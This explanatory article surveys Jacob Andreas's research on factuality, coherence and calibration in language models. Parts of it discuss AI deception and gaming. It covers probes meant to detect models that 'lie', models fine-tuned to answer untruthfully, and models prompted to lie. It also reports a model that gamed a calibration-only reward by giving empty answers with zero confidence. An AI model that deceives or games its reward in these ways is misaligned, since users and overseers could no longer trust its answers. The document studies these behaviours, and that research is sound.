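# Jacob Andreas on factuality, consistency and calibration in language models

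## What it means for a language model to believe what it says

Jacob Andreas is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the MIT AI lead of the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. His group studies language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one line of work, the group investigates whether these models hold anything like beliefs, and how to train them to give answers that are accurate, consistent with one another and suitably confident.

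A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. This procedure doesn't require the text to be true or the model's answers to agree with one another. In *3 Questions* (2023), an interview with Rachel Gordon of MIT, Andreas said he had asked ChatGPT to describe his group's research and it named five papers. Four did not exist, and the fifth was by a colleague in the United Kingdom with whom he had never written anything. He suspected that such models have difficulty building a coherent picture of the world, partly because the transformer (their network design) has no obvious place to put a belief, and partly because their training text comes from many people who believed different things. He said it was "really unclear" whether anything inside a model corresponds to a belief about the state of the world. He did not think models would always have this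 difficulty. In the short term, he worried that people struggle to catch a model's false statements and faulty code because they look the same on the surface as correct statements and working code.

Andreas described the remedy more exactly in an August 2024 lecture, *Language Models as World Models*. A model that believes some proposition P, he said, "should also believe everything that P entails". He compared a model's stored facts to a map of the solar system, which may leave a great deal out but should not show Mercury so large that it would run into Venus. He also described an edit by his group that broke this consistency. They had altered a model's internal representation of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, so that the model wrote about him as chief executive of Apple. If asked who runs Google, the model would still have named Pichai, because the researchers had not changed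 its representation of Google.

By October 2025 the goal had widened to models that "not only model the world but also model themselves", as Harvard's Berkman Klein Center put it when announcing Andreas's talk *Belief, Uncertainty, and Truth in Language Models*. In practice, this means models that can estimate when their own answers are likely to be right. According to the announcement, training for coherence and calibration as well as accuracy can make models both more factually consistent and more reliable in the confidence they express. The center also raised governance questions about how large models should present information and what standards should guide the way they express doubt. Lance Eliot, who covered the talk for Forbes, quoted further questions from the presentation, including "What's the right tradeoff between accuracy, consistency, and predictability?" Others concerned how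 to communicate uncertainty so that users form an accurate picture of the model, and how much personalization is too much. Personalization directly affects consistency, since a model that adapts its account of the facts to each user will contradict itself from one user to the next.

### Factuality, coherence and calibration

A model can meet some of these aims without meeting others, as Andreas assumes when he asks about tradeoffs. Factuality is how often a model's statements about the world are true. A model is coherent, or consistent, if the statements it treats as true do not contradict one another. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to a set of answers, 70% of them are right. Here are three imaginary models that each make four statements about Australia.

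| Model | Statements | Confidence in each | True | Strong only in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra is the capital. Sydney is the capital. The currency is the dollar. The country lies in the southern hemisphere. | 100% | 3 of 4 | Factuality |
| B | Sydney is the capital. Canberra is not the capital. Parliament meets in Sydney. The capital lies on the coast. | 100% | 0 of 4 | Coherence |
| C | Canberra is the capital. Sydney is the capital. Melbourne is the capital. The country lies in the southern hemisphere. | 50% | 2 of 4 | Calibration |

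Model A is mostly right but names two capitals for the same country, with complete confidence in both. Model B's statements are consistent but all false. Model C's confidence matches its success rate exactly, yet it gives three rival capitals a 50% chance each, which adds up to 150%. Factuality and consistency are not fully independent, because a model whose statements were all true could not contradict itself. Any contradiction therefore proves that at least one statement is false, even to someone who cannot tell which. Deductive Closure Training, which Andreas's group published in 2024, uses this fact.

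The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

Suppose a model gives ten answers.

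| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.27, where 0 would be perfect. Comparing average confidence (67%) with overall accuracy (60%) would show a gap of only 7 points, because overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second largely cancel. But ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model had put 60% confidence on all ten answers, its ECE would be 0, but a user couldn't tell which six were right.

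### Asking a model and reading its internal state

None of these definitions establishes what it means for a model to treat a claim as true. In the abstract of another talk, *Language Models as World Models?* (2025), Andreas wrote that some of the debate over what models represent is about terminology, but that the most important questions are empirical. His group's main empirical study of truthfulness is *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), in which Liu, Casper and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to judge whether a claim is true.

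Querying a model means giving it a question as text and reading the probability it assigns to each possible answer. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states, rather than its answer probabilities, as input and estimates whether a claim is true. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that a model computes from text and then uses to compute the next word. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers. They gave the model a question with a candidate answer, took the final hidden state of the last layer, and fitted the weights on question-answer pairs that people had already labeled correct or incorrect.

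The two methods can disagree. In the paper's example, a model asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer gives high probability to "yes", while the probe favors "no". Earlier studies had found probes slightly more accurate than queries overall, and some researchers concluded that models "lie", meaning they encode the truth but output something else.

Liu and colleagues pointed out that both methods yield probabilities, so a disagreement can take several forms. They defined three.

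- Confabulation: the query is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure. On the Sting question, the query might put 95% on "yes" and the probe 55% on "no". The formal signs are high query confidence and high entropy in the probe's prediction, entropy being a measure of uncertainty that peaks, for a yes-or-no question, at 50%.
- Deception: the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, say 95% "yes" against 95% "no". The researchers kept this word for continuity with earlier work and disclaimed any view about intentions. The pattern, they wrote, is necessary but insufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.
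- Heterogeneity: each method does better on a different subset of the questions. The probe comes out ahead overall if its subset is the larger.

They tested two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions derived from web searches. SciQ contains science exam questions, for which the researchers kept only the right answer and one wrong one. CREAK contains true and false claims that crowdworkers wrote. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column shows the results of combining the two methods.

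| Questions | Model | Query | Probe | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate than the query every time, by margins from under one point to more than twenty. Deception explained little of this gap. On BoolQ and SciQ, cases where the query was right and the probe wrong were nearly as common as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Most disagreements involved uncertainty on at least one side, which made them confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. CREAK is weak evidence of lying because the queries did hardly better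 than chance, and the researchers, who used a single prompt template for each experiment, thought it likely that better prompts would change the results.

They attributed much of the probe's advantage to calibration. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its queries were reasonably well calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two. Better calibration raises accuracy only when it changes which answer ranks first, but it can easily do so. For example, a model biased toward "true" regardless of the claim will score about 50% on a balanced dataset, and a classifier trained on labeled examples can correct that bias. The CREAK results are consistent with such a bias.

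The combination was a weighted average of the two probabilities:

p(combined) = λ × p(probe) + (1 − λ) × p(query)

The researchers chose the weight λ for each dataset on 500 separate examples. The average beat the probe alone in four of the six cases, by only 0.2 points on BoolQ and 0.3 on CREAK, and by 0.9 and 1.9 on SciQ. The researchers call the SciQ gains nearly as large as the probe's own lead over the query, but by their own figures the gains are between a third and just over two fifths of that lead. The gains still matter, because adding the query could not help if the probe already read out everything the model had stored. In his 2024 lecture Andreas called the combination "goofy" and doubted that anyone would want it in practice, but he drew the same lesson. He said that models sometimes "know" things, a word he put in "big scare quotes", that they do not output, and sometimes answer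 well on matters for which nobody has found a working probe.

### Why a better probe does not show that a model lies

A probe's higher overall accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has hidden knowledge, because the totals don't determine which method is right on each question. In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, Stephen Casper, who shared first authorship with Liu, described the tempting inference that if a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a probe gets 75%, the model knows the answers to the remaining 5% but outputs something false. With the same totals, out of 100 questions, both methods might be right on 60, the query alone on 10, the probe alone on 15 and neither on 15. The model's output would then be right on 10 questions that the probe gets wrong.

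The comparison also favors the probe, which is trained on many labeled examples of the task, while the model is given none. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL (trained it further) on correct question-and-answer pairs. Querying the fine-tuned model then outperformed probing the original by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, but probing remained 1.7% ahead on BoolQ. Casper reported the same pattern in unpublished experiments with probes trained on the consistency of paired statements instead of labels. He concluded that researchers should be careful not to favor a method merely because it uses the model's internals.

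This comparison weakens the case that the models lie, but doesn't refute it. Fine-tuning changes the model, so better answers afterwards don't show how the original model used the information it had. On CREAK, a linear probe scores 71% and querying the model scores 50%, so the hidden states contain information related to truth that the answers don't reflect. But there is no evidence here that the model uses this information as its own view, since a probe can recover a property from the activations even if the model's computation doesn't use it. Lying in the human sense also requires, among other things, some grasp of what the listener believes, and Liu and colleagues said that models like GPT2-XL and GPT-J had none.

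Later research has raised the more basic question of whether truth probes detect truth at all. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argued on empirical and conceptual grounds that existing probes generalize badly and are unlikely to measure what a model believes. For example, probes that work on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. Training on more varied data seems to fix part of this problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of accuracy on unfamiliar data, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust results. It proposes that models contain several internal signals of truth, some general and some specific to a domain. Liu and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of question, so their results don't show whether the probes would work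 on other kinds. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identified three flawed assumptions in existing probing methods and built a replacement that can also classify a statement as neither true nor false.

A harder problem is that truth is usually correlated with other properties. When a model answers ordinary questions correctly, the true answer is also the answer it is about to output, so a probe fitted on such cases may have learned to recognize either. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separates the two with role-play, in which the model adopts a persona with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes failed this test. Further datasets, in which truth was inversely related to some other property, showed that many probes strongly tracked whether the model was following its instructions, or how likely the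 response was as text.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes contrary evidence from a 2024 experiment on models that researchers had fine-tuned to answer untruthfully in certain contexts. In those contexts, researchers could usually still recover the correct answer by probing the middle layers, though later layers sometimes matched the false output. So a model can give a false answer while representing the correct one internally, at least when someone has trained it to behave that way. Liu and colleagues seldom found this pattern in two small models without such training, but that is not a reason to expect its absence in other models, and they warned that future models might be more complex in this respect.

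In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for counting a model's internal representation as a belief: accuracy; coherence; uniformity, meaning that the representation works the same way across subjects; and use, meaning that the model relies on it in producing its output. The accuracy figures in *Cognitive Dissonance* measure only the first. The most extensive recent test, Cooney and Africa's *Did you lie?* (2026), suggests that the field has still not met the standard. Evaluating a lie detector requires cases in which the model demonstrably believes the opposite of what it outputs, and Cooney and Africa found that many models built to provide such cases fail to do so. They constructed 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning. They also tested four detectors, two of them probes, on 31 openly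 available models that they had prompted to lie. Detection of prompted lies was better in more capable models, but Cooney and Africa concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Andreas's group had meanwhile tried to reconcile a model's conflicting answers without looking inside it. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2024), now mainly of historical interest, starts from the fact that a model may generate one answer to a question and endorse a different one when asked to judge the candidates. The method turns these two uses into players in a game. A generator receives a secret instruction to be correct or incorrect and picks an answer from a list, such as Honolulu, Chicago or Nairobi for Barack Obama's birthplace. A discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator had. Both score 1 if the guess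 is right and 0 if it is wrong, so they do best by agreeing on which answers count as correct. They would score just as well by settling on Nairobi as the correct answer and Honolulu as the incorrect one, so the researchers subtracted a penalty that grows as each player moves away from the model's original probabilities. Over 5,000 rounds the players adjust to each other, with no change to the model itself, and the answer they converge on becomes the output. With this method, LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, outperformed LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B on several benchmarks, though they have roughly nine and 77 times as many.

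## Training a model on the consequences of its own claims

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) came from Andreas's group in the same year as the Consensus Game and describes a method that changes the model itself. In Deductive Closure Training (DCT), a model generates statements that follow from a claim and statements that contradict it. Researchers then fine-tune the model on the ones most likely to be true together.

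Ordinary training makes the statements in the training text more probable, but not necessarily the statements that follow from them. DCT addresses this gap by using the fact that models are often better at relating two pieces of text than at recalling facts. For example, a model that can't correctly answer how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may do so once the prompt gives his dates as 1889 to 1977. It may also infer from those dates that he didn't live in the 21st century. DCT uses this ability during training so that the model can later answer without the supporting facts in the prompt.

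Akyürek and colleagues want a model to be complete as well as coherent. A model is complete if, whenever it assigns high probability to a claim, it also assigns high probability to everything that claim implies. A model with both properties is closed under deduction. They regard closure as necessary for truthfulness, but it isn't sufficient, because Model B in the earlier table could assign high probability to every consequence of its false claims and still be wrong.

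### From a seed document to new training data

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a seed document, which in these experiments was a short claim or question.
2. Prompt the model to list statements that follow from the seed and, separately, similar-looking statements that contradict it.
3. Optionally, double-check the list. The model judges whether the seed really implies or contradicts each statement, and the researchers discard any statement that doesn't get a confident yes.
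4. Query the model for the probability that each statement is true, including the seed. The prompt first shows it a few labeled claims (one says that the moon is made of obsidian, label "false").
5. Consider every way of labeling the statements true or false, rule out those that break a logical relation to the seed, and choose the most probable of the rest.
6. Fine-tune the model on the statements labeled true. For fact-checking tasks, statements labeled false are also useful, as examples of claims to which the right response is "false".

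In step 5, the probability of a set of labels is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. If the seed is true, every implication must be true and every contradiction false. In an invented example, the model gives the seed "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" a 0.6 probability of being true. It gives the implication "Some human structure is visible from the Moon" a probability of 0.2 and the contradiction "No human structure is visible from the Moon" a probability of 0.9.

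| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Probability | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.108 | no |
| true | true | false | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012 | yes |
| true | false | true | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432 | no |
| true | false | false | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.048 | no |
| false | true | true | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.072 | yes |
| false | true | false | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008 | yes |
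| false | false | true | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288 | yes |
| false | false | false | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.032 | yes |

The most probable row, at 0.432, accepts each of the model's judgments, but it is inconsistent. Among the consistent rows, the highest score is 0.012 with a true seed and 0.288 with a false one. DCT therefore relabels the seed as false, although the model on its own gave "true" the higher probability.

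A false seed places no constraint on the other statements. This is right for implications, since a false claim can have true consequences. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" implies that Australia has a capital. But the rule doesn't compare the generated statements with one another, so it accepts the last row of the table, even though "some structure is visible" and "no structure is visible" can't both be false.

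The rule also lets the other statements count against the seed but never in its favor, because if the seed is false, each of them takes the label the model already prefers. A true seed to which the model gives a probability of 0.4 will still be labeled false, however many of its consequences the model accepts.

The model can generate the seeds itself, which requires no outside data and allows the kind of relabeling shown above. Seeds can also come from a trusted source, or they can be new facts that someone wants to add to the model. In the last two cases, the researchers fix the seed as true, and step 5 only discards statements that conflict with it.

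### What the formal analysis shows

Akyürek and colleagues gave conditions under which training a model on its own text should make it more accurate. Their result, Proposition 1, covers a simplified version of DCT with one implication per seed, no consistency step and unlimited generated data.

For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, the first assumption is that every seed from which the model might generate that question has an answer that is correct with probability at least p*. The second is that putting a correct seed in the prompt raises the model's chance of answering the question correctly, on average, from p to at least p ÷ p*. If p is 0.6 and p* is 0.8, correct seeds must raise that chance to at least 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. After training, the model's chance of answering correctly is then at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as before training.

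So the proof shows only that accuracy does not fall, although the proposition is that it rises. Guaranteeing a rise takes a stronger condition, such as correct seeds helping by more than the second assumption requires. If they raised the chance to 0.8, accuracy would end at 0.64 or higher.

The analysis makes demanding assumptions. Since p ÷ p* can't exceed 1, the seeds must be at least as reliable as the model's existing answer to the question. That is plausible when the model derives obscure facts from famous ones, but not when the seed is a popular misconception. The analysis also omits the consistency step, which mattered in the experiments.

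### Results with Llama-2-7B

All the experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so the results are now useful mainly for comparing methods. On CREAK's true-or-false claims, the version without outside data performed as follows.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompting with a few examples | 71.7 |
| DCT on seeds only | 80.0 |
| DCT without the consistency step | 77.5 |
| DCT | 83.5 |
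| DCT with double-checking | 83.7 |

The clearest finding is that training on implications and contradictions without checking their consistency gave a lower score than training on seeds alone. Training on seeds alone provided most of the gain, and its score was not significantly worse than the full method's.

A test that gave the researchers access to the unlabeled evaluation claims supports the same conclusion. A model trained on related claims scored 84.5%. Adding implications and contradictions lowered the score to 80.3%, and double-checking them raised it to 85.5%. A model that reasoned about consistency while answering, with no training, scored only 77.7%.

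The most direct test of coherence used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model judged both claims true in 34.4% of pairs before training and 19.2% afterwards. It labeled both correctly in 49.6% of pairs, up from 36.8%. But the published figures also imply that it judged both false in 27.6% of pairs, up from 18.4%, so some of the improvement in coherence came from the model labeling more claims false overall. Training on seeds alone reduced the share of pairs in which it judged both claims true almost as much, to 20.4%.

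Model editing, or changing particular facts in a trained model, is a harder test of completeness. A model that learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's wife. MQuAKE tests this with invented facts and multi-hop questions, which require combining a new fact with others. For this test, Akyürek and colleagues also used "correlative" implications, which the model produced by first listing facts related to the edit and then drawing conclusions from the edit and those facts together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

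| Method | 10 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT (direct changes to the model's weights) | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo (looking facts up in an external memory) | 15.3 | 11.4 |
| DCT, simple implications | 20.0 | 8.1 |
| DCT, correlative implications | 41.7 | 12.3 |
| DCT, both kinds | 30.0 | 15.4 |

DCT's large lead at 10 edits was measured on only 30 questions per run. In the single run with 1,000 edits, its best version was 4 points ahead of MeLLo but still got about 85% of questions wrong. The prompt for correlative implications also contained an example much like the test questions, which named the head of the country where Stephen Hawking was supposedly born. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on answers to the test questions rather than from combining facts better.

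The third benchmark concerns the Reversal Curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails when a question starts from B. Exchanging the names in a true sentence can make it false. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the right test uses the inverse relation instead. For example, "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" implies that Karen Lawrence has a child named Jennifer. This table shows the percentage of correct answers in the trained direction and in reverse.

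| Training statements | Fine-tuning, same | Fine-tuning, reverse | DCT, same | DCT, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child to parent | 95.3 | 2.2 | 87.9 | 48.3 |
| Person to description | 83.7 | 3.7 | 81.3 | 10.7 |
| Description to person | 99.7 | 3.0 | 99.7 | 15.7 |

DCT improved results in all three tests but scored close to 50% in only one. On person-to-description statements, an older method that fine-tunes on the model's own continuations of each fact scored higher than DCT in the reverse direction, at 27.0%, but only 54.3% in the trained direction. DCT can teach only the consequences that the model generates, and with the general-purpose prompt, the model generated the reversed statement for just 6% of person-to-description claims.

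### Plausible is not the same as implied

Despite the name "deductive closure", Akyürek and colleagues found that only 30% of the simple implications and 36% of the correlative ones in a sample of the MQuAKE generations followed strictly from the edit. They judged 78% and 69%, respectively, to be plausible. In one case, the edit linked the basketball player Chauncey Billups to pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, and the model inferred that he was born in Finland. That is a reasonable guess, but many people play sports from other countries, so training on it teaches the model a new claim that doesn't follow logically from the edit.

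In a sample of 100 implications and contradictions for CREAK, about three quarters were valid. Double-checking raised the valid share to 82% but removed two thirds of the sample.

The experiments also covered only the seed's immediate implications, whereas a deductive closure includes the implications of those implications. And if a model confidently accepts a false seed and its false implications, DCT will reinforce all of them. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledged that the method could perpetuate hallucinations, and that someone could use it to train a model on consistent misinformation. The editing tests already involve something similar, since a model passes them by inferring the consequences of an invented fact.

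### Deeper trees, explicit rules and learned training text

Andreas and other collaborators addressed some of these limits with a method for detecting false statements, described in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They objected that earlier methods, including DCT, treat a model's truth probabilities as if they were calibrated. On one set of labeled statements, a model gave at least 90% confidence to 65% of the true ones but also to 32% of the false ones.

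Their method breaks a statement into parts, generates premises for and against it, or generates corrected versions of it. It then repeats this on the resulting statements to build a tree. The method treats the truth of each statement as unknown and the model's confidence as noisy evidence about it. It combines this evidence from the leaves to the root to get one probability for the original statement.

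Unlike in DCT, related statements can count in favor of the original. Suppose a model gives a true statement a confidence of 0.1. Starting from even odds, the researchers' published conversion rates give the statement a 29% probability of being true based on that confidence alone. If the model also gives high confidence to one implication and very low confidence to one contradiction, the probability rises to 43%.

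Hou and colleagues reported gains of 3% to 9% over the best competing methods on two sets of statements, many of them scientific. On generated biographies, their method did worse than a simpler one that samples more responses and looks for disagreements. Their method is also slow, because the number of statements grows exponentially with depth. They stopped at two layers. The method does not change the model.

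Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, built consistency into training. People supply the facts and rules, so the method doesn't depend on the model to work out what follows from what. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the total probability the model gives to combinations of truth values that obey a rule. In the Great Wall example, the model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its implication 0.2. Only "claim true, implication false" breaks the rule, and its probability is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The permitted combinations have the remaining 0.52, so the penalty is −ln 0.52, or about 0.65.

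Their results show that training a model on one kind of consistency can weaken another. When they trained Llama-2-7B on implications alone, its answers were consistent with 99% of the implications tested. But its consistency on negation, which requires accepting exactly one of a statement and its opposite, fell from 34% to 1%. Training on both kinds of rule gave 76% for implication and 82% for negation. The method needs correct rules in advance, so it suits well-organized subjects better than open-ended text.

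Another approach is to learn what text to train on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) takes DCT's implications as its starting point. The paper is from MIT and shares an author with the DCT paper, but Andreas is not an author. For each passage, a model writes several candidate sets of training text. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on each set, test each copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage, and train the model to write more text like the set that worked best.

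Training Qwen2.5-7B on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, barely above the untrained model's 32.7%. Adding the model's own implications raised this to 39.7%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning on writing those implications, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. This is good evidence that a model can learn to write better study material. It is weaker evidence about closure, because the reward was accuracy on questions about the passage, not agreement with the rest of the model's knowledge. Later updates also weakened what the model had learned from earlier ones, and each candidate set of implications took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate.

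### Getting a new fact to propagate

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely how a model can learn a new fact without absorbing its consequences. Edited models often state the new fact and then retract it. A model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and, a sentence later, that it is in Paris. When the researchers made an unedited model begin its answer with the new fact, it went on to contradict the fact in 95.6% of cases, so damage from editing isn't the main cause. Giving the model a short story explaining how the change came about reduced this to 6.6%. The researchers then trained models to answer without the story as they would have answered with it, which brought the rate as low as 1.8%.

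*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) combined a similar story with multi-hop questions that the model writes for itself, an approach close to DCT's correlative implications. On models much larger than Llama-2-7B, the method improved accuracy on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions by an average of 90% relative to the best competing method.

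*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports the strongest result on using a new fact without written reasoning, and it challenges the idea of training on consequences. Suppose a model learns that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, and then has to name the head of state of her country. Fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan" when asked about her citizenship. But to name the head of state, the model needs to represent Japan internally when it processes the words "her country". Shi found that ordinary fine-tuning did not move the model's representation of those words any closer to Japan.

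Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a training penalty that moves the hidden state for "her country" towards the one the original model produces when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. A second penalty discourages changes to the hidden states for other people's countries. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B on 213 questions in which the new fact is only an intermediate step.

| Method | Correct (%) |
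|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 30 |
| CaKE (adds practice questions that require reasoning) | 27 |
| Gao and colleagues' approach | 34 |
| Original model, with its original facts | 54 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 |

Shi did not test DCT, but CaKE also trains a model on worked-out consequences, and it helped only on questions whose answers already appeared in its training text. The 54% figure also shows that the model often failed to combine two facts in a single step even when both came from its original training, so its existing knowledge was far from closed.

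LEGIBLE also has drawbacks. After an edit, the model still answered 92% of the unrelated questions it had previously got right, but only 66% of those about the same relation for other subjects. The main experiments also trained a separate small add-on for each case. When Shi taught the model 20 facts at once on another benchmark, it answered 41% of two-step questions correctly, compared with 11% after fine-tuning and 66% when the question named the intermediate entity.

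For many practical purposes, retrieval may be better than editing the model. Retrieval finds the updated fact in an external store and puts it in the prompt. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), which predates LEGIBLE, compared it with editing methods. On a benchmark of the consequences of edits, retrieval scored 0.44 with Qwen2.5-7B, while three methods that store the change in the model's weights or in an added module scored between 0.14 and 0.17.

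## Rewarding a model for knowing when it may be wrong

Deductive Closure Training is meant to make a model's claims consistent with one another, but it doesn't show users which claims are doubtful. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a numerical confidence (verbalized confidence) alongside each answer. Andreas and Yoon Kim were the senior authors. The paper was first released in July 2025 and appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The figures here come from the May 2026 revision.

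### Why ordinary training encourages guessing

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a question, a program compares its answer with the known correct one, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

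Under this reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. As Damani put it in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure." RLVR gives a correct guess the same reward whether the model presents it as certain or unlikely, but in practice models trained this way become overconfident. When Damani and colleagues asked their RLVR model for its confidence, nearly all its figures were between 90% and 100%.

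### A reward for honest confidence

Their alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a penalty that depends on the stated confidence, q:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0, as in RLVR. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, which means the average penalty is smallest when the forecaster states the true probability. Here is what a model earns for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

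| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward simplifies to:

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so honest confidence always gets the highest reward for a given answer. The remaining term, p², rises with p. An honest 80% answer gets a reward of 0.64 and an honest 60% answer gets 0.36, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. These are the two parts of the paper's main theorem. They describe the best possible behavior under the reward but don't guarantee that training will reach it.

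The second part matters because a calibration penalty on its own is easy to exploit. A model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state zero confidence and incur no penalty. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

Adding a reward for correctness doesn't fix this for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest 20% answer would then earn, on average:

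0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.30

An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, gets a reward of 0, so the model does better by not trying. The theorem requires a limit on how much more the rule penalizes a right answer than a wrong one at the same confidence q. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds the reward of 1 for being correct. For the logarithmic score, it grows without limit as q approaches 0.

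Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem on an artificial task, in which a model saw up to five draws from five options of unknown probability and had to predict the next draw. A model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while one trained with the Brier score made real predictions and got 34.4% right. But on ordinary questions, a model trained with the logarithmic score did not do this and performed only slightly worse than one trained with RLCR.

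### Results on factual questions and mathematics

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To vary the uncertainty, they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score.

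One baseline was a separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. Others were a linear probe on the RLVR model's hidden states and the average probability that the RLVR model gave to the words of its answer. The tables show ECE, the gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers trained two versions of the classifier, and the tables show the one with the lower out-of-domain ECE.

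| Trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | Out-of-domain ECE | Out-of-domain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR + classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR + probe | 63.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
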